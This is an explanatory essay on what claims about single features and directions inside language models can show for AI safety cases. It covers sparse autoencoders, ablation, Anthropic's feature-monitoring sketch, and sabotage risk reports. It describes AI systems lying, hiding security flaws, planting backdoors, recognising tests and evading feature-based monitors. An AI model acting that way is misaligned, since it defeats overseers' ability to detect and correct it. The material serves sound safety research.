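# What Claims About Single Features and Directions Can Show About an AI Model's Safety

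## Features, directions and bounded claims about them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. A large language model, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, contains billions of learned numbers, and nobody can yet tell from them how the model arrives at most of its answers. Researchers can, however, identify internal patterns that go along with recognisable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, bugs in code or the refusal of a request. This lets them make small, checkable statements, for example that a pattern labelled "deception" stayed inactive throughout a set of tests, or that the pattern behind refusals was still present after further training. How well such statements support the conclusion that a model is safe depends on exactly what they state, and stating them exactly requires some technical definitions.

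### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. The list has a fixed length d, often several thousand, so an activation is a vector in d-dimensional space.

Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain in their survey of the field, the layers communicate through a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention module, which mostly moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single token. Both add their output to what is already in the stream. Leaving out a normalisation step, the activation h after layer L is a running sum:

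```
h(L) = token embedding + all attention and MLP outputs of layers 1 to L
```

A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. It therefore makes sense to try to split an activation into meaningful parts, and to experiment by adding or subtracting a vector by hand.

A direction is a vector in the same space. To measure how far an activation extends along it, one scales the direction to length 1 and takes the dot product, which gives the projection. Suppose d is 3 and the direction is r = (3, 0, 4). Its length is 5, so the unit version is u = (0.6, 0, 0.8). For a token with activation h = (2, 1, 2):

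```
u · h = 0.6×2 + 0×1 + 0.8×2 = 2.8
```

The activation (4, 1, −3) is longer than h but projects to 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so it has no component along r. Some researchers instead report the cosine similarity, which divides the projection by the length of the activation (for h, 2.8 / 3, or about 0.93). If h doubles, the projection doubles to 5.6 but the cosine does not change.

Reading the projection as the strength of a concept assumes the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form of this hypothesis is that directions are the best representation of every concept, and the weak form is that this holds for only some concepts. Barez and colleagues find decent support for the weak form and list counterexamples to the strong one, including concepts that spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings. The superposition hypothesis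 is that models encode more concepts than they have dimensions. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and they interfere with each other. When two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a strength of 20 along one produces a projection of 2 along the other, even if the second concept is absent. A small non-zero projection therefore means little by itself, and any claim that a direction is "silent" needs a threshold.

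### Two ways to obtain a feature

A feature is a direction or unit that researchers take to represent one human-understandable concept. There are two usual ways to get one.

The simpler way is the difference in means. One collects two sets of prompts that differ in the concept of interest, runs the model on both, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

```
r = (mean activation on set A) − (mean activation on set B)
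```

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find what they call the refusal direction. If the activations in the toy example averaged (4, 1, 5) on harmful instructions and (1, 1, 1) on harmless ones, the difference would be the (3, 0, 4) from above. The second coordinate is 0 because it is the same in both averages, and the length, 5, is the distance between them.

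The method returns whatever separates the two sets of prompts on average, whether that is refusal, harmfulness or some habit of phrasing. Arditi and colleagues extracted a "refusal direction" by contrasting harmful with harmless requests. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also extracts a "refusal direction", but by contrasting prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. The two contrasts overlap heavily, since chat models refuse most harmful requests, but a harmless prompt that the model refuses by mistake is grouped with the harmless requests in the first and with the refused prompts in the second. Identifying a direction therefore requires knowing the prompt sets as well as the name.

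The other way is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few active units from a large dictionary. The units are its latents. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model of the AI company Anthropic, works in two steps. An encoder computes how active each latent i is on an activation x, and sets negative values to zero:

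```
f_i(x) = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)
```

A decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up one direction d_i per latent, each in proportion to how active that latent is:

```
x̂ = b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + ...
```

Training adjusts the vectors e_i and d_i and the constants b_i and b so as to minimise the average of

```
‖x − x̂‖²  +  λ × (sum over i of f_i(x) ‖d_i‖)
```

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes latent activity, so that most latents stay at zero on most tokens. It includes the length of d_i because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making every f_i tiny and every d_i huge. The number λ sets how heavily sparsity counts relative to accuracy.

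Because of this trade-off, a latent can be at zero even when some of its direction is present in the activation. Suppose a single latent has a decoder direction of length 1, and an activation has a component of size a along it. If the autoencoder could choose the latent's value f freely, it would minimise (a − f)² + λf by setting f to a − λ/2, or to zero if a is below λ/2. Templeton and colleagues used λ = 5, so in this idealised case every component below 2.5 gives a value of zero, and every larger one is underestimated by 2.5. Real encoders only approximate this, and 2.5 is small on the paper's scale, where the typical activation in a stream of 4,096 numbers would have a length of 64. The paper reports this underestimation, called "shrinkage", as a known flaw of the method.

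A dictionary can also miss a concept entirely. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. If the model represented a concept in the remaining variance, which was up to 35%, there could be no latent that activates for it.

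Researchers do not specify which concepts the autoencoder should learn. After training, a researcher or another language model looks at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short label describing it. The label is a hypothesis about the latent and does not affect the latent's value.

### Steering and ablation

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change it and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple α of the unit direction to the activation:

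```
h′ = h + α u
```

With α = 5, the toy activation (2, 1, 2) becomes (5, 1, 6) and its projection rises from 2.8 to 7.8. When Arditi and colleagues added their refusal direction at one layer and every token, chat models began to refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. To steer with a sparse autoencoder latent, one adds the latent's decoder direction. Templeton and colleagues used a variant, fixing a latent at a chosen value. When they fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its usual maximum, Claude's answers described Claude as the bridge.

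Steering uses the decoder vector d_i, while the encoder vector e_i determines whether the latent fires. Training does not force the two to point the same way. A successful steering experiment therefore shows that d_i can change the model's behaviour in the expected way, but not that the latent fires whenever the model's own activations move along d_i.

Directional ablation removes the component along a direction:

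```
h′ = h − (u · h) u
```

The toy activation becomes (0.32, 1, −0.24), whose projection onto the direction is zero. Arditi and colleagues make this change at every layer and token so that later layers can't add the direction back.

Zero is not necessarily a neutral value, though. The harmless prompts in the toy example average (1, 1, 1), which projects to 1.4, so setting the projection to 0 by ablation puts an activation below the harmless average. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that there is no guarantee a model can process an ablated activation normally, and reports a model that produced nonsense after ablation. A change in behaviour after an ablation could always be the result of damage to something else.

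### Safety cases

Claims about features would have to be put to practical use in safety cases. British nuclear power regulators introduced safety cases in 1965, and other safety-critical industries have since adopted them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) repeats the standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application and operating environment.

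*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its illustration, the objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objective, such as the claim that the model lacks each of a list of dangerous capabilities. The evidence includes evaluation reports and the findings of outside testers. The scope states the conditions under which the safety case is valid, such as who has access to the model and how much further training it may receive before a new case is needed. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

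Developers have already considered using features in such arguments. One of the sketches that Anthropic published in 2024 relies on monitoring the latents of a sparse autoencoder. A finding about a latent enters at the bottom of the hierarchy, as evidence about the size of its activations on some tokens. The rest of the argument has to connect that evidence to the objective at the top, which concerns deaths per year in the world. The finding has to be precise before anyone can judge that argument.

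### The fields of a bounded internal claim

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that, without such precision, reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A later study found both partly right, but the first two used such different methods that nobody could compare their results directly.

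A bounded internal claim is about a named feature or direction, in a named model, on a named set of inputs. It has seven required fields.

- **Model checkpoint**: the saved set of weights. A product name is too vague, because developers update the model behind it, and the same latent can behave differently before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset).
- **Layer**, together with the token positions. A sparse autoencoder belongs to the layer it was trained on, as *BLOCK-EM* (2026) notes. Positions vary too: *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reads the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt in one model and at the fifth from last in another.
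- **Detector**: the exact vector or latent. For a difference in means this includes both prompt sets, and for a latent it includes the autoencoder and the latent's number in it.
- **Label**: what the researchers think the detector stands for. Deleting the label leaves the measurement true, but without it nobody would care about the measurement.
- **Threshold**: the value that separates "silent" from "active", or "intact" from "changed". It should be fixed before the analysis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives the reason: a claim that misses a bar set in advance has failed in a definite way, and its author cannot quietly shrink it into a weaker claim that passes.
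- **Input distribution**: which prompts, from where, and whether the detector runs on the prompts, on the model's responses or on both.
- **Statistic**: what one computes from all the readings, such as their maximum, their mean or the share above the threshold.

The following inactivity claim is an invented example about a real latent, #10, which fires on the speech of morally dubious characters. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found this latent at OpenAI using an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, and described it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They numbered latents by how much their average activation rose when fine-tuning on bad advice made GPT-4o broadly malicious.

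> In checkpoint C of GPT-4o, the "toxic persona" latent (#10) of Wang and colleagues' middle-layer autoencoder stayed below an activation of 1.0 at every token of 440 responses, ten for each of the 44 prompts in their misalignment evaluation. The testers fixed the threshold before they looked at any readings.

The choice of statistic matters. Suppose the responses total 88,000 tokens and the latent reaches 50 on one of them. That token would make the claim as written false, but it would add less than 0.001 to the mean, so a claim about the mean would still hold. Wang and colleagues compared mean activations before and after fine-tuning, which is a good way to detect a shift across all of a model's responses but poorly suited to detecting a rare event.

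An intactness claim has more parts, because it compares two checkpoints and because "intact" means both that the direction still exists and that it still does its job. Again the numbers are invented:

> Checkpoint B is checkpoint A after fine-tuning on dataset D. In each checkpoint, the direction labeled "refusal" is the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, taken at layer 14 and the last prompt token. The two directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. On 100 other harmful instructions, ablating A's direction at all layers and tokens lowers the refusal rate by at least 80 percentage points in both checkpoints, and the two drops differ by at most 5 points. Ablating any of 20 random directions lowers the refusal rate by at most 2 points. The testers fixed all of these bounds in advance.

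The cosine similarity tests whether the direction is present, and the ablation tests whether it affects refusal. Both tests are needed because fine-tuning could leave the direction in place while later layers stop responding to it. Ablating random directions checks whether any ablation would disrupt refusal. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports its results this way, with held-out samples of 238 and 584 harmful audio clips, confidence intervals, and random directions that moved its refusal measure by at most 0.02. It adds a stricter control, a direction fitted to the difference between two sets of benign inputs, which has the same geometry as the refusal direction but no contrast in harm.

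### Stronger claims that look similar

People most often overread claims like these as claims of **necessity**, meaning that the model cannot show the behaviour without the feature. An inactivity claim does not imply necessity, since it reports readings and no intervention. The intactness claim does report an intervention, and Arditi and colleagues call their direction "necessary and sufficient" for refusal. They observed that refusals fell sharply on 100 harmful instructions under a particular ablation. Reading this result as causal requires assuming that the ablation removed the intended thing and damaged nothing else that matters for refusing. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section stating such assumptions, although the papers commonly offered measures such as ablation effects as causal support. Their sample was small and hand-picked.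 A second audit, of 30 papers, found a similar pattern, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules. Even when the assumptions are stated, necessity on 100 prompts does not establish necessity on untested prompts.

A claim about a single direction or latent can also be overstated as a claim about **the whole concept**. "The refusal direction is intact" sounds as if refusal were intact. Barez and colleagues warn against this inference, because a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal need not be the only structure that represents refusal, or a complete one. The same is true of latents. Templeton and colleagues describe one that fires on misspelt variables, division by zero and invalid function inputs, and they label it a code error feature. They say they have not shown that it covers all errors in code, and they suspect that many other latents represent errors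 too. A concept can also be split among several latents, or a more specific latent can absorb some of its cases. In all these situations, a detector based on one direction or latent can fail to fire when the concept is present.

The inference that matters most for safety is from a feature being inactive to the model lacking a **disposition**, a tendency to do something when the circumstances call for it. A disposition can be present without showing, as sugar is soluble even while dry. A model that would deceive its operators if it had something to gain and little chance of being caught has that disposition even during tests that offer no such opportunity, and a perfectly accurate deception detector would not fire on any of them. Templeton and colleagues make a related distinction between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. They caution that activity in a latent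 for dangerous AI does not imply malicious goals, since the model might use it to explain that it is harmless. Likewise, a feature's inactivity on a set of prompts does not show that a disposition is absent, because it reflects only what the model computed on those prompts, and a disposition also concerns what it would compute on others.

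## The argument from a silent feature to a safe model

Getting from a silent deception feature to a safe model takes further premises. Suppose the model is a coding assistant, and the danger is that it hides a security flaw in some software and lets its users believe the code is sound. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Silence: the feature labelled "deception" stayed below its threshold in every test.
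2. Label: the feature responds to deception by the model, and not to something that merely accompanied deception in the examples behind the label.
3. Coverage: it responds to every relevant kind of deception, not only to some.
4. Necessity: the assistant cannot hide a flaw without representing deception.
5. Resemblance: if the assistant would hide flaws in deployment, it would also hide one in at least one of the tests.
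6. No avoidance: training has not taught the model to do the same thing without activating the feature.

If the label and coverage premises hold, the feature's silence implies that the model did not represent deception during the tests. If the necessity premise also holds, the model hid no flaws during the tests. This conclusion is useful on its own, because testers who read the code can miss a well-hidden flaw. The resemblance premise extends the conclusion to deployment.

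If the other five premises hold for the final model, the conclusion follows without the no-avoidance premise. But researchers usually gather evidence for the label, coverage and necessity premises on other examples or earlier checkpoints, and that evidence is out of date if later training has broken the link between the feature and deception.

### Dropping the premises one at a time

The argument depends on the feature being silent during the tests. Suppose the testers read the feature only at the last token of each prompt, but it fired later, while the assistant was writing a false assurance. They would report a silent feature even though the assistant had deceived them in the tests they cite.

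The feature could also be silent because it is mislabelled. Suppose it fires on text about deception, such as spy novels and news about fraud, and was labelled from such texts. When the assistant claims that its code has passed a security review that never took place, the feature stays at zero because the conversation is not about deception.

A feature can miss cases even when its label is roughly right. One that fires only on false statements will miss an assistant that says nothing false but leaves the flaw out of its summary. If the feature also fires on jokes and bluffs, it will cause false alarms when used as a monitor, but that doesn't weaken an argument from its silence.

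Necessity matters because a model could do harm without representing any intention to mislead. For example, someone might plant training examples that teach the assistant to write a certain flaw whenever a file mentions a certain company. The model might then produce the flaw out of habit, as a typist repeats a misspelling, and the deception feature would correctly stay silent.

Resemblance fails if the assistant deceives people only when it has access to a live payment system and none of the tests provides one. No-avoidance can fail if developers penalise the model during training whenever the feature fires, because training can reduce the penalty either by removing the deception or by shifting it to a direction that the feature doesn't pick up.

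None of the premises has to be certain, but they have to hold together. If the testers have established silence and each of the other five premises independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. (The model may of course be safe even if the argument fails.)

These cases are invented, but one experiment comes close to several of them. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game of hidden allegiances. A prepared transcript made the model the secret leader of one side. The other players demanded to know its allegiance, and lying was the best way to win. All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers then examined features of a Gemma model with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Most of these were inactive during most of the lies, and only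 a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception-related features down to their minimum did not stop the lying, although the same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

A claim that "deception and betrayal" was inactive would thus have been true of most of these transcripts, even though the model was lying in them. The experiment does not show which premise failed. The labels could be wrong, the features could cover other kinds of deception, or lying in a game might not require what they represent. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, with between 2 and 30 trials per model. Lying in a game where the rules encourage it may also look different inside the model from lying to its operators.

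### Anthropic's interpretability sketch

The fullest published version of the argument is the sketch based on monitoring latents in Anthropic's 2024 *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. At the time, Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, a level of capability in its safety policy. Roger Grosse, who wrote the sketches, imagines a developer who can no longer argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. The developer also cannot rule out that the model can sabotage the company's work, undermine its oversight, or behave well in tests only because they are tests.

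All the evidence in the sketch is hypothetical. Grosse assumes the experiments have turned out well, and he writes that none of the three sketches fully addresses the sabotage risk.

The central claim, C1.1, is that the model will be unable to sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without triggering an alarm based on its features, which would lead to a detailed analysis of the session. To build the alarm, the developer trains sparse autoencoders on every layer and looks for features that match a list of concepts related to sabotage. A weaker model that has not itself raised concerns about sabotage labels the features automatically. The developer also notes which features fire when someone instructs or steers the model to misbehave, then sorts the candidates by hand.

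Features of moderate concern, such as deception, will sometimes fire in harmless conversations, so only frequent activity is a warning sign. Features of high concern, such as intent to carry out a harmful plan, should fire so rarely in harmless use that one activation justifies ending the session. If they fire more than a handful of times in deployment, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

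Since the developer reads the features during deployment itself, C1.1 does not need tests that resemble deployment. It does need a reason to trust the alarm, which is the purpose of four validation steps:

- **V1.1** tries the alarm on three model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In each of them, some features of concern fire every time the model turns against its developers, and they stay silent in harmless situations. Switching them off prevents the harmful behaviour. The developer can reuse features learned on the pretrained model, provided that their meaning survives later training. Otherwise it has to rerun the whole search on each organism, without using any information about how the organism came by its flaw.
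- **V1.2** deals with features that the dictionary might have missed. Researchers measure how many training examples it takes to plant a reliable backdoor (a behaviour that appears only in a specific context) and how many repetitions an autoencoder needs to learn a feature. If the numbers were 1,000 and 100, an autoencoder trained on a tenth of the pretraining data would on average see 100 examples of the backdoor, just enough to learn its feature. Grosse expects naturally occurring misalignment to need more examples than a deliberate backdoor, so a dictionary that catches backdoors should catch it too.
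- **V1.3** concerns "truth features", which seem to track whether the model treats a statement as true. The developer steers them so that the model accepts either that it is in a test or that nobody is monitoring it, and compares the two conditions. In the imagined results, the model is no more capable when it takes itself to be unmonitored, never misbehaves, and shows no significant difference in the features of concern. V1.3 checks that the truth features fire, and change behaviour, as their label predicts.
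- **V1.4** is a game between two teams. The red team builds a misaligned model by any method, as long as it can explain how such a flaw could plausibly arise in training. It knows the blue team's procedure but not the specific features. The blue team runs the whole procedure and, in the imagined results, catches the misaligned model every time.

To support the no-avoidance premise, the developer follows a separate rule of never using the features in training, so nothing rewards the model for keeping them inactive. Grosse finds it implausible that the model could work out how to suppress its own features without such a signal. He adds that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption, and that it is unclear how. One reader proposed an experiment that is already possible, which is to ask Claude for a travel guide to San Francisco that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature as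 little as possible and see whether larger models are better at it.

The rule has a drawback if training on the features turns out to be useful, and Grosse thinks a weaker version might be enough. The rule also doesn't stop a developer from selecting for silent features without training on them, by withdrawing every model that sets off the alarm and keeping the first one that doesn't.

Grosse lists further limitations that affect most of the premises. He calls missing features a hard problem, particularly for backdoors, and V1.2 might require an impractical number of samples. The features might also be unstable. If the model's representations change over a long conversation, it could reason strategically in a way that the learned features cannot detect. Whether a feature is harmful might depend on its circuit, the group of components that compute something together, in which case no list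 of single features would be enough. Steering the truth features might produce activations so unusual that the model detects something odd.

The argument depends heavily on the model organisms, and real misalignment might arise through mechanisms that none of them has. With only three organisms, an alarm that worked on only half of all possible kinds of misalignment would still pass every test one time in eight if the organisms were chosen at random. They are not chosen at random, because researchers build the kinds they know how to build. The game in V1.4 has a related problem. If the red team wins a round and the blue team then improves its procedure and wins all the later rounds, it is unclear whether the procedure has passed or the blue team has merely fitted it to a small set of organisms.

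### Whether ablation can establish necessity

C1.1 is a claim of necessity, supported mainly by the finding that switching off the features stops the harmful behaviour in the model organisms. In a public discussion of the sketch, one critic asked why this should count as strong evidence. The ablation shows that certain features contributed to sabotage in one model. Sabotage might also come from an unknown combination of other features, or from a mechanism that features describe badly. (Even within one model, other components can partly restore a behaviour after an ablation, which researchers call self-repair.) The critic also expected the evidence to weaken as systems become more intelligent and can commit sabotage in more ways.

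One respondent said the evidence would be persuasive if the feature were necessary for every case of defection in a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and if researchers found it with very little optimisation on those cases. The respondent would then be fairly confident (more than about 80%) that the feature would catch any particular attempt by a scheming ASL-4 model. If a catch also came with convincing proof and led to a shutdown, the risk from the deployment would fall more than fivefold.

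The condition about optimisation guards against coincidence. In a dictionary with millions of latents, some will by luck separate a few dozen cases of defection from harmless behaviour, so a latent that researchers picked for doing this has not yet passed any test. The replier doubted that anyone would find a feature that met both conditions. Other worries were false alarms and the possibility that the organisms would coordinate to route their misbehaviour through one feature to spoil the evaluation.

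The 80% is one person's judgement, not a measurement, and it falls well short of "unable". It can also be read in two ways, which give different results for repeated attempts. If each miss is independent, a model that tries three times escapes detection every time with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. If 80% is instead the chance that the alarm works on this model at all, the model escapes all three times with probability 20%, the same as for one attempt. The critic's worry about unknown mechanisms supports the second, less favourable reading, because a model that sabotages by a route the alarm can't detect can use that route on every attempt.

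### Finding a feature that almost never fires

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill raised the problem of how the developer would find a feature of high concern before validating it. Such a feature hardly ever fires in ordinary use, but an autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training data, and automatic labelling needs examples of the feature firing.

The developer therefore has to look beyond normal use, and Goldowsky-Dill considered several ways to do so. The developer could learn the features on the model before its safety training, or from transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write. Prompting the model to behave badly is probably not enough, because the model should not take catastrophic actions even when asked. Steering it into bad behaviour might work, but it is unclear how to apply features learned on the steered model to the unsteered one.

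Every option depends on the feature transferring to cases where the deployed model misbehaves of its own accord. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could gather enough evidence to consider this likely, but would find it difficult to be highly confident. Features of moderate concern are easier to find, since models lie harmlessly when they play a shady car salesman. A feature learned from that role-play might also fire when a model vouches for backdoored code, and he wanted researchers to test that transfer too. The dormant features that DeLeeuw and colleagues observed are a small piece of evidence against assuming that features transfer.

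Those defending the sketch agreed that this was an open problem. If no single feature was informative enough, a circuit or a rule about several features might be. For instance, the alarm could go off when the feature for a harmful plan is active but the features that attribute the thought to a fictional character are not.

That rule would help with another limitation on Grosse's list. A feature for the intent to carry out a harmful plan will presumably fire when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. If a commercial model runs a million sessions a day, one false alarm in 100,000 sessions means ten a day, and under the sketch the developer withdraws the model after only a handful. But the combined rule also introduces a new kind of failure, because the alarm stays off if the model frames a real plan as a story or if the fiction feature fires by mistake. A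 silent alarm is therefore informative only if the developer has understood both kinds of feature correctly.

### Later versions of the argument

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a more ambitious idea called enumerative safety, in which researchers would decompose the model into all of its features and inspect the whole list for dangerous ones. Because the list would cover everything the model can represent, the researchers hope it could justify a claim about deployment even on inputs unlike any test. This argument doesn't assume that deployment inputs resemble test inputs, but it requires far more complete coverage, since researchers would have to interpret every unit accurately and be confident that they had missed none. Finding deception on the list would also prove little, because a capable model needs the concept to understand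 a novel. The paper suggests that researchers may need to understand the algorithms that use features to tell innocent ones from inappropriate ones.

Anthropic's later arguments about real models rely much less on features than its sketch did. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first complete argument of this kind, and was mainly about Claude Opus 4. It concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not fully negligible. According to one reader's summary, it used no interpretability methods.

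Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, uses interpretability as part of its argument. One of its main claims is that an alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals, meaning harmful goals that the model pursues across a wide range of situations. Another is that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. The first claim is a null result, and its value depends on the second.

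As part of the assessment, interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation. Anthropic considers it likely, though not certain, that this work would have caught misaligned goals active in many different contexts. It does not think the work would likely have caught misalignment confined to contexts the researchers did not study, so it does not assert the resemblance premise for that kind of misalignment. Anthropic also writes that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to settle the matter by studying the model in isolation, and it draws on other evidence, such as the model's training, its capabilities and the record of earlier models.

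The report describes real versions of some of the sketch's imagined steps. Anthropic ran most of its important evaluations both with and without steering meant to suppress features that could lead the model to treat a situation as a test. It had also tried its auditing methods on model organisms. An automated audit identified 7 of 10 quirky behaviours that researchers had given a model through its instructions, and a person working with an auditing agent found all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. But these exercises tested whole audits rather than a feature alarm. Only one of the major exercises, on the older and weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, involved extensive work to make the flaw hard to discover.

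METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the assessment found no evidence of dangerous coherent goals, but is "uncertain" whether the model could have hidden them. Its main objection concerns the assessment's sensitivity. It expects that models can recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and it points to some less severe misbehaviour that the assessment missed. It also recommends that Anthropic set aside some assessment techniques and never optimise against them, which is a broader form of the sketch's rule against training on the features.

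METR nevertheless agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence from the model's use rather than from inside the network. Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

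## Whether a feature's label is true

A latent's label is a guess, which is easy to forget because researchers usually refer to the latent by its label. "Deception" may be a phrase that a language model wrote after reading fifteen snippets of text. Any error in the label also affects a claim that the latent is inactive, and some errors weaken that claim much more than others.

### How researchers write and score labels

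A person or language model usually writes a feature's label from only short excerpts of a large body of text, taken from around the places where the feature activates most strongly. Researchers often add a few excerpts where it activates more weakly.

One way to score a label is simulation. A model given only the label predicts how strongly the feature will fire on each token of some excerpts, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Another way is to give a model the label and some excerpts and ask whether they match. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a version called fuzzing, in which certain tokens in the excerpts are marked, sometimes the wrong ones, and the model decides whether every marked token fits the label. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade roughly 1,000 activations of each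 of four features on a scale from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text).

Researchers can also test a label in the opposite direction, by having a model write new sentences that should activate the feature if the label is right. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for five such sentences and five neutral ones per label. A label passed if the feature's mean activation was higher on the first five than on the neutral five. This test is lenient. If the feature reaches 10 on one of the first five sentences and stays at zero on the other nine, the means are 2 and 0, so the label passes even though the feature did not activate on four of the five sentences meant to activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that this criterion may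 oversimplify how features behave, and they chose it for comparing labelling methods across thousands of features.

### Three claims in one label

Someone who says that a feature represents deception could mean any of these:

1. When the feature fires, deception is present. The share of activations for which this is true is the label's precision.
2. When deception is present, the feature fires. The share of cases for which this is true is the sensitivity.
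3. Turning the feature up or down changes the model's output in a way that has to do with deception.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses sets to distinguish precision from sensitivity. It treats a concept as the set C of inputs to which it applies, and an autoencoder unit as the set N of inputs that activate it. Perfect precision means that N lies inside C, and perfect sensitivity means that C lies inside N. In the paper's illustration, three units fire on every tiger, but one of them also fires on cars. That unit covers tigers, but "tiger" is the wrong description of what it responds to. Both properties also depend on which inputs one considers. A unit can separate tigers from everything else in a dataset and still fire on many other things outside that dataset.

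Invented counts show how far the two can come apart. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 texts contain deception, and that two features respond to them as follows:

| | Fires on deceptive texts (of 100) | Fires on other texts (of 9,900) | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 19 | 1 | 19/20 = 95% | 19% |
| Feature B | 98 | 902 | 98/1,000 = 9.8% | 98% |

Anyone who reads A's activating excerpts will label it "deception", since 19 of the 20 excerpts fit. But A does not fire on 81 of the 100 deceptive texts. B would probably get a vaguer label, because nine in ten of its excerpts contain no deception. Yet B is by far the better feature for an inactivity claim, because it fires on all but two of the deceptive texts. An inactivity claim is about texts on which the feature doesn't fire, and precision is computed without those texts.

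Raising the threshold tends to improve precision. The strongest activations of Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, are nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other landmarks. But raising the threshold can only lower sensitivity or leave it the same. A developer who picks a high threshold because the examples above it look clean also makes it easier for the feature to stay below the threshold, so finding that it did is less informative.

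Templeton and colleagues tried to establish the first and third claims for their features. They say they had more difficulty with sensitivity, because it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way, and because a feature may represent something narrower than its excerpts suggest. The problem is worse for more abstract concepts. As a basic check, they tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it fired strongly on each. Nobody has a comparable set of sentences that is certain to cover every kind of deception.

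### Labels that fit their examples and little else

Before sparse autoencoders came into use, researchers had found how misleading top examples can be. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. A neuron here is one of the numbers in the activation. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with dates. Among sentences from novels, they described people pulling documents and walkie-talkies out of pockets and bags. A researcher who looked at only one of these collections could have labeled the neuron with confidence.

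To see whether this was typical, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. Across the four text collections, a neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns. Both annotators also found a pattern for 27 of 33 directions picked at random, so a coherent set of top examples isn't even good evidence that a direction stands for anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the geometry of activation space, where each collection occupies its own region and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction within one collection are therefore likely to be neighbours and to have something in common.

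They recommend testing labels on several datasets. A label used in a safety claim has to be tested on the data named in the claim. For example, a label based on web pages has to be tested again on coding-agent data before it supports a claim about a model working as a coding agent.

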